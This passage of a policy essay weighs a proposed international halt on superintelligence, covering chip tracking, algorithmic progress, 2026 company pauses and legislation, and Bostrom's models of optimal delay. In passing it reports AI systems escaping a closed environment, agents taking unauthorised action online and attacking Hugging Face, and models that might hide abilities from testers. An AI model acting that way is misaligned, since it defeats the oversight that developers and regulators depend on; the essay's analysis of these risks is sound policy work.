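The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. By then, governments should also have strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build the system cautiously. World leaders might add other conditions, such as progress on unemployment and the concentration of power.

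### Finding the chips and watching the research

Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make, so enforcement would start with the chips. Governments would track new ones from the factory and look for existing ones using sales records, intelligence, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

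An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small group with unregistered chips could therefore cross the lower threshold unnoticed, but would need years to cross the higher one.

Inside monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

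Research is harder to monitor than hardware. Scher and colleagues note that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned work, so governments could interview them and encourage their colleagues to report violations. Inspectors could also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, but a theorist who never trains a large model would leave them little to find.

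States that stayed outside the agreement would get no AI chips or chip-making equipment. If one tried to build a superintelligence, coalition members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. These could include sabotage or military force, which would be extremely dangerous to use against a nuclear power.

### Which kind of delay fits which danger

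A halt until alignment is solved fits the timing claim, that workable methods exist but people won't find them soon enough. The draft agreement mainly proposes this kind of halt. So does a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it safely and control it, and it adds a political condition, strong public support.

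If the impossibility claim is true, that consensus should never come, and it would be more honest to call for a permanent ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, their bill would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions or could threaten humanity. It would also suspend work on less advanced systems until regulators had set safety requirements. A permanent ban also suits people who think even an aligned superintelligence would be too dangerous. But someone who accepts the insufficiency claim might be satisfied with a halt until institutions were ready as well.

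A slower pace fits the view that alignment is ordinary engineering, in which developers can find and fix faults if they have enough time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes roughly this position. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes him as writing that a stop or pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely.

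In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom favours a fourth option in many of the cases he models. Developers would move quickly to a highly capable system and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This makes most sense if people can find and fix the remaining dangers once they have the system, and much less if the system can deceive its testers or do harm before its release, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another.

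### Better algorithms on the same chips

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone could then train it without approval, in two weeks on 16 H100s. Such a model wouldn't be a superintelligence, but the same trend would later bring larger models within reach.

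Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

The coalition could lower its thresholds as algorithms improved, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it is possible. Their main answer is the research ban, which would have to be very effective. The stronger genetic methods followed by a decade of alignment research would take at least 35 years. For the hundredfold gap between the thresholds to last that long, algorithms could improve by only about 14 percent a year. If each year under the ban still brought six months' worth of ordinary progress, the gap would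 close in under nine years. A halt of five or ten years therefore looks much more achievable than one long enough for a new generation of researchers to grow up.

### Secret projects and broken halts

A hidden cluster of 1,600 H100s, worth about $50 million at 2025 prices, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster four years, so inspectors would have more time to find the most ambitious projects, unless a government was hiding a much bigger data centre.

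A country could also leave the agreement openly. Since the draft lets countries keep their chips, one that left might train a powerful system before others could stop it. If countries destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, one that left could need a decade or more to train such a system, but people would lose much of the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version as a compromise, and they admit it may not be the best balance.

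Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A halt that restrains only careful developers is one example. Suppose that building a superintelligence now carries a 20 percent risk of disaster, and that 20 years of research would reduce this to 5 percent. If the halt breaks, however, a secret or careless project gets there first, with a 40 percent risk. If p is the chance that the halt holds, then

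risk with a halt = 5% × p + 40% × (1 − p)

This is below 20 percent only if p is above about 57 percent. If a broken halt left the risk at 20 percent instead, even an unreliable halt would be worth trying, as far as this risk is concerned. So the case for a halt depends on both how likely it is to fail and who would be ahead if it did.

A pause can also come at the wrong time. If safety research barely advances while everyone waits, people put up with the drawbacks of waiting and gain little. If nothing alarming happens for years, voters may refuse to support another pause when they need one. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that chips will become harder to track as they spread. This is a good reason to start counting chips early, whatever one thinks about when to stop training.

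### The rush when a pause ends

If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every two years during a 20-year halt, because people keep buying them to run existing models, a developer with the same share of the stock could use about 1,000 times as much computation after the halt as before. The first new model might be so much stronger than the last one that developers could learn little about it from tests on the old models.

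The coalition could avoid this by raising the limit gradually. Three tenfold increases would use up the extra computation, and researchers could study each new generation before the coalition allowed the next. The draft doesn't rule this out, since it permits changes to the thresholds. But this approach works only if the coalition ends the halt deliberately. If the agreement collapses, every developer will have the extra chips and a reason to hurry.

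### Power for the enforcers, and benefits forgone

The halt would give governments new ways to control AI infrastructure and track researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but think the present course is much more dangerous. They expect that one to ten people would control a superintelligence if a private company built it now. They propose limiting the enforcers' authority to narrow purposes, sharing it among countries and making its use transparent.

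Their comparison favours a halt over a race, but a slower pace under ordinary regulation might avoid both the race and some of the surveillance. The council's members would also be the states best placed to cheat. A government that inspects everyone else's data centres might be tempted to keep one of its own running for "defensive" research.

People would also lose benefits by waiting. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year, and he expects an aligned superintelligence to be able to cure the diseases that kill many of them. The draft preserves the benefits of today's models and of narrow medical AI but gives up any that only a more general system could provide. The United States would also lose its lead, and inspectors might learn commercial and military secrets.

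### What companies and governments have done

The delays so far have been short and voluntary. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment, and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), says that one part of the pause lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned run restarted on 28 August. Anthropic also temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised action on the internet during tests, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

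Amodei then called for a more general slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them:

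- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block dangerous ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
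- Regulators would block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period would slow progress most when AI was speeding up its own development. If a new generation takes six months to develop, a three-month wait makes each generation take 1.5 times as long. If AI has cut development time to one month, the same wait makes each generation take four times as long. The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait.

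Amodei differs most from the MIRI researchers on the fifth principle. He prefers limits on capability to limits on computation, and he proposes no specific values. A capability limit would avoid blocking large but harmless models. But developers can't measure what a model can do until they have trained at least part of it, and a deceptive model might hide some of its abilities. Regulators can check compliance with a computation limit before training begins, although the limit becomes a worse guide to danger every year as algorithms improve.

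Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents this as an experiment rather than a permanent commitment, and says no incident prompted it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that careful practice and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He thinks Anthropic's standards are still badly inadequate and that its pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to race.

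### Promises and binding rules

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits. A company that signed it could still train whatever it liked if it decided that a competitor was getting ahead.

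Several bills in Congress would go further, but none had become law by early December. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which came days before the bill, began inside a test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

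The FRONTIER Act, another of the bills, covers transparency, audits and incident reports. Such rules could make a later halt easier to verify, but they wouldn't stop anyone from training a more capable model. Sanders plans to reintroduce his ban in January, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities meets. AP expects supporters of any binding rules to struggle, partly because Trump opposes measures that might hold the industry back.

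The United States and China have also only made promises so far. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Before the two countries' November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

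Even the incident channel needs rules that don't yet exist. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

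Nearly everything in the draft agreement is still missing. The two countries haven't agreed to limit training, count chips or admit inspectors. The draft uses export controls on chips against states that refuse to join, but the United States uses them against China, the partner it would need most. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (ANI, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). Scher and colleagues themselves say the political will doesn't exist and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. The incident channel could be a small step of that kind.

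### What rules and research can each do

Rules can reduce dangers that come from people's choices. They can stop a company from skipping tests to keep up with rivals that skip them, and make it harder for a cult or a group of plotters to get an unrestricted system. They can also help a company director who wants to keep her human staff but can't afford to unless her competitors do the same. Better alignment wouldn't remove the pressures on any of these people, and it might help the plotters.

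A regulator can't order a company to use a method that nobody has invented. If a powerful system hides a bad goal, an inspector needs a test that can reveal it, and only research can supply one. A halt that lasts until alignment is solved can end only if research solves it. Without progress, governments would eventually have to choose between a permanent ban and building a superintelligence that was hardly safer than it would have been before the halt.

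A halt might make some of that research harder. Christiano expects people to learn a great deal from systems slightly stronger than the last ones, and the draft agreement would forbid developers to build them. Researchers could still study existing models, which they are far from understanding, and work on theory. Yudkowsky would probably consider this a good trade, since he doubts that lessons from weaker systems will carry over to a superintelligence. Someone who trusts those lessons more has a reason to prefer slower development to a halt, because it would give researchers better evidence, though less time.

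## How long it is worth waiting

During any delay in building a superintelligence, people it might have saved will die. Bostrom compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Someone with severe heart disease might put off an operation until surgeons get better at it, but she could die while she waits. How long she should wait depends on how fast the surgeons are improving.

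His models use a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the interests of people who might exist later. The best delay can differ by decades between the two views.

### Launching now or never

Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability P of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

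(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

Launching a superintelligence would raise life expectancy if the risk, P, is below about 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on how much life the superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 percent.

But this test only compares launching now with never launching. A launch with a 90 percent risk passes it, yet would be a terrible choice if a few years of research could halve that risk.

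### Waiting for safer methods

Bostrom next assumes that safety research cuts the risk by the same proportion every year, while 2.5 percent of people die each year as they wait. This table gives the delay that maximises life expectancy:

| Yearly cut in risk | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
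| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 31.4 years follows from Bostrom's formula. His own table has 14.3 years there, apparently by mistake.

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research is neither very fast nor very slow. If research cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, a short wait removes most of it. If research cuts a 50 percent risk by only 1 percent a year, a year of waiting lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which is too little to make up for the deaths during that year.

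These results hold if a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as one now. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, the centuries they might gain are worth less to them, so they should risk less to get them. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, this discounting raises the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years.

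A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry. With the same discounting and a 10 percent yearly cut in risk, the best delay falls to 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good and to 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good. It never falls below about 3.6 years in Bostrom's formula, however good life becomes, because a catastrophe would destroy that better life too. He also allows for people caring more about their next few decades than about extra centuries, which raises the 6.7-year delay to 8.4 years.

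Old and young people have conflicting interests that the averages don't show. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, with no discounting, the same formula implies that someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years, while someone with 8 years left should want to launch at once. Bostrom adds that people who are ill or poor have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off usually shortens the best delay. Old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people to hurry for their parents' sake, but he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

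### Why the best pause may come late

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In one of his scenarios, developers finish the system in five years, and until then research cuts the risk by 5 percent a year. After that, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for one year, and then more slowly. If the risk today is 50 percent, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after building the system, just long enough for the two fast periods.

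If developers could build the system immediately, the best choice under the model would be to do so and still pause for only 1.3 years. By Bostrom's figures, skipping the first five years raises the risk at launch from about 20 percent to 26 percent, but in the model this is outweighed by fewer people dying while they wait.

This result depends on the assumed burst of progress, which would be much smaller if the finished system could hide its faults.

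In another model, developers don't know the risk but learn about it from tests. A system with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe fails each test 30 percent of the time. Such tests identify very risky systems fairly well but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Testing shortens the average wait in some scenarios and lengthens it in others. The best plan is a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed date, though it helps only if developers are willing to follow it.

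### Adding a risk that waiting cannot remove

In Bostrom's basic model, people can bring the risk as close to zero as they like by waiting long enough. If the impossibility claim or the insufficiency claim is true, some risk will remain however long people wait. The following illustrative calculation, which is not one of Bostrom's results, adds this residual risk to his model.

Let P0 be the risk of launching today, f the part that waiting can't remove, and k the speed at which research removes the rest. After T years, the risk is

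P(T) = f + (P0 − f)e^(−kT)

Let m0 be the yearly death rate before a launch and m1 the rate after a successful one. Life expectancy is then

(1 − e^(−m0T))/m0 + e^(−m0T) × (1 − P(T))/m1

The first part is the time that people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the years of life that follow. Differentiating with respect to T shows that waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

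−P′(T) > m0(1 − P(T)) − m1

The left side is how fast waiting lowers the risk. The right side is the cost of waiting, which comes mostly from people who die before a launch that would have saved them. The small term m1 allows for the ordinary life that people enjoy in the meantime. Setting the two sides equal gives the best delay:

T = (1/k) × ln[(P0 − f)(k + m0) / (m0(1 − f) − m1)]

With P0 = 50 percent, k = 0.1, m0 = 1/40 and m1 = 1/1,400, the best delay is about 9.5 years if there is no residual risk, and the risk at launch is 19 percent. If the residual risk is 20 percent, the best delay falls to about 6.6 years, and the risk at launch rises to 35 percent. If the residual risk is above about 38 percent, the best plan is to launch at once.

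People should launch sooner when research can't remove some of the risk, because waiting is then less useful. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points if research can remove all of it, but by less than 3 if 20 points are permanent. Just as many people die during that year in either case. The permanent risk still makes the outcome worse, lowering life expectancy under the best plan from about 899 years to 772.

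The result is different for someone who thinks launching today would be worse than never launching, which in this model means P0 is above 97 percent. If P0 is 99 percent, a residual risk of 90 percent lengthens the best delay from about 16 years to 18. If the residual risk is also above 97 percent, the best choice is never to launch.

Alignment research can't lower the residual risk f, by definition, but better governance might. Suppose it would cut f from 20 percent to 5 percent. If this were certain to happen in 10 years, waiting for it would raise people's life expectancy from 772 years to about 924. It would be worth waiting if the cut took less than about 21 years. The stronger genetic methods of human enhancement would need a halt of at least 35 years, which is too long on the person-affecting view even if they were certain to lower f by the same amount.

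### Counting future generations

If future generations count equally, the deaths during a 40-year delay may matter much less than whether humanity survives. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that, on this impersonal view, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

The simplest impersonal model, which Bostrom credits to a 2021 post by Binder, maximises the chance that humanity survives until a launch and that the launch succeeds. Superintelligence is assumed to end other threats, such as engineered pandemics, so waiting means living with them for longer. If b is the yearly risk of extinction from these threats, the chance of success is

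e^(−bT) × (1 − P(T))

Waiting raises this chance as long as

−P′(T)/(1 − P(T)) > b

In other words, people should wait until the chance of a successful launch is growing no faster, in proportion, than the background risk is using up their chance of surviving to see it. With the same P0 and k, and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the best delays are much longer:

| | No residual risk | 20% residual risk |
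|---|---|---|
| Best delay, person-affecting view | 9.5 years | 6.6 years |
| Risk at launch, person-affecting view | 19% | 35% |
| Best delay, impersonal view | 39 years | 36 years |
| Risk at launch, impersonal view | 1% | 21% |

The residual risk again shortens the delay, but only slightly. On this view, people lose so little by waiting that they should remove nearly all of the removable risk before launch.

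The longer wait would lower the life expectancy of people alive today. Launching after 39 years with no residual risk would give them about 545 years, less than the 700 they would get from launching at once with a 50 percent risk. But they could protect future generations by giving up far fewer years. Under the plan that is best for people alive today, they could expect 899 years, with a 19 percent risk at launch. If they gave up a tenth of those years, they could wait nearly 20 years and cut the risk to 7 percent.

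The best delay also depends heavily on the background risk. If that risk were 1 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, the best delays on the impersonal view would fall to about 17 and 14 years. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* suggests that delay will tend to reduce the total risk of extinction if the risk from AI is high compared with all other extinction risks. This rule is useful only if waiting lowers the risk from AI. If the risk from AI stayed at 50 percent however long we waited, delay would only add background risk.

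Enhancement and better governance look much more worthwhile on the impersonal view. If either cut the residual risk from 20 to 5 percent after 35 years, the chance of success would rise from about 76 to 91 percent.

The model also implies that people should launch eventually, however high the residual risk is, because a constant background risk would destroy humanity sooner or later. But people might reduce the background risk without superintelligence. If that risk fell fast enough, humanity might have a 90 percent chance of surviving without ever launching. Launching with a 20 percent residual risk would then be a mistake on the impersonal view, unless superintelligence would improve the future enough to justify the added risk.

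### A risk that continues after launch

Bostrom's and Binder's models treat the danger from AI as a one-time risk at launch. If aligned systems can become misaligned over time or criminals can misuse them, the danger continues for as long as the systems run. A yearly extinction risk of 1 percent after launch would reduce life expectancy in Bostrom's model from 1,400 years to about 93. The highest initial risk at which launching now is better than never launching would then fall from 97 percent to 57 percent.

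Bostrom describes a 2024 paper in which the economist Charles Jones asks how long people should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The answer depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value to people.

Suppose the AI raises people's income by 10 percent a year, with a 1 percent yearly risk of killing them, and they value a year of life at six times their present yearly income. They want to maximise their chance of survival multiplied by the value of the life they end up with. If every doubling of income is worth as much as the last, they should run the AI for 40 years, at a total risk of 33 percent. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the last, they should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent, because they would already have much of the benefit that more income could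 bring and would be risking their lives for the remainder.

According to Bostrom, Jones finds that people should tolerate a much higher total risk if AI also lowers death rates. A rich person may have little use for more money but still want another century of healthy life. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on the medical treatments superintelligence might provide, and would be far weaker if narrower AI could provide them too. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence could make a much longer wait worthwhile. He models the effects of a sharp fall in death rates but does not estimate how likely one is.

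### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, though Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that they matter. Bostrom says he is examining only one perspective, which Häggström calls "a kind of deniability clause" because policymakers may still take the results as advice. Häggström also thinks the models replace what people want with a narrow measure of their well-being. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

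Bostrom answered similar criticism in the discussion under his paper. He said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be one part of a more plausible, complex view, so it is worth finding out what it implies. That is reasonable, but the calculations here suggest that the omitted part could easily have the larger effect on the answer, since counting future generations raises the best delay from 9.5 years to 39.

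Another commenter pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Suppose people in 1900 had been able to take a 5 percent chance of living another 1,400 years and a 95 percent chance of extinction. Their average life expectancy would have risen to 70 years, so the gamble would have been worth taking under Bostrom's simplest model, although probably no one alive today would have been born.

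A critic in the same discussion imagined giving 3 percent of humanity another 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97 percent. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the killing would also be worthwhile under the simplest model. Bostrom notes that P can stand for the expected share of people who die. The critic argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider a 97 percent risk of extinction worse than the killing, because the survivors could still have descendants.

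Bostrom replied that the model shows only what would raise life expectancy under its assumptions, and that his later models include some of what it leaves out. He also suggested that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. Choosing victims at random would give everyone the same chance, but it would leave some people with far longer lives than others, which egalitarians may reject.

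The critic replied that the later models have the same problem, though with lower numbers. For example, if a 50 percent risk falls by 5 percent a year, then under Bostrom's basic timing model the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32 percent. I think the comparison shows that life expectancy shouldn't be the only guide. Bostrom may be right that killing is worse than allowing a risk, but launching a system with a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is also an act, not just a risk people allow.

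Häggström's remaining objection is that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build a superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimous consent because he thinks that requiring it would amount to a ban. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in the paper. When a commenter complained that the surgery analogy ignores the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that an analysis of the risks can help her make it.

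But a heart patient risks only her own life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence first decides for both an 80-year-old who wants to launch at once and a parent who would rather wait 39 years.
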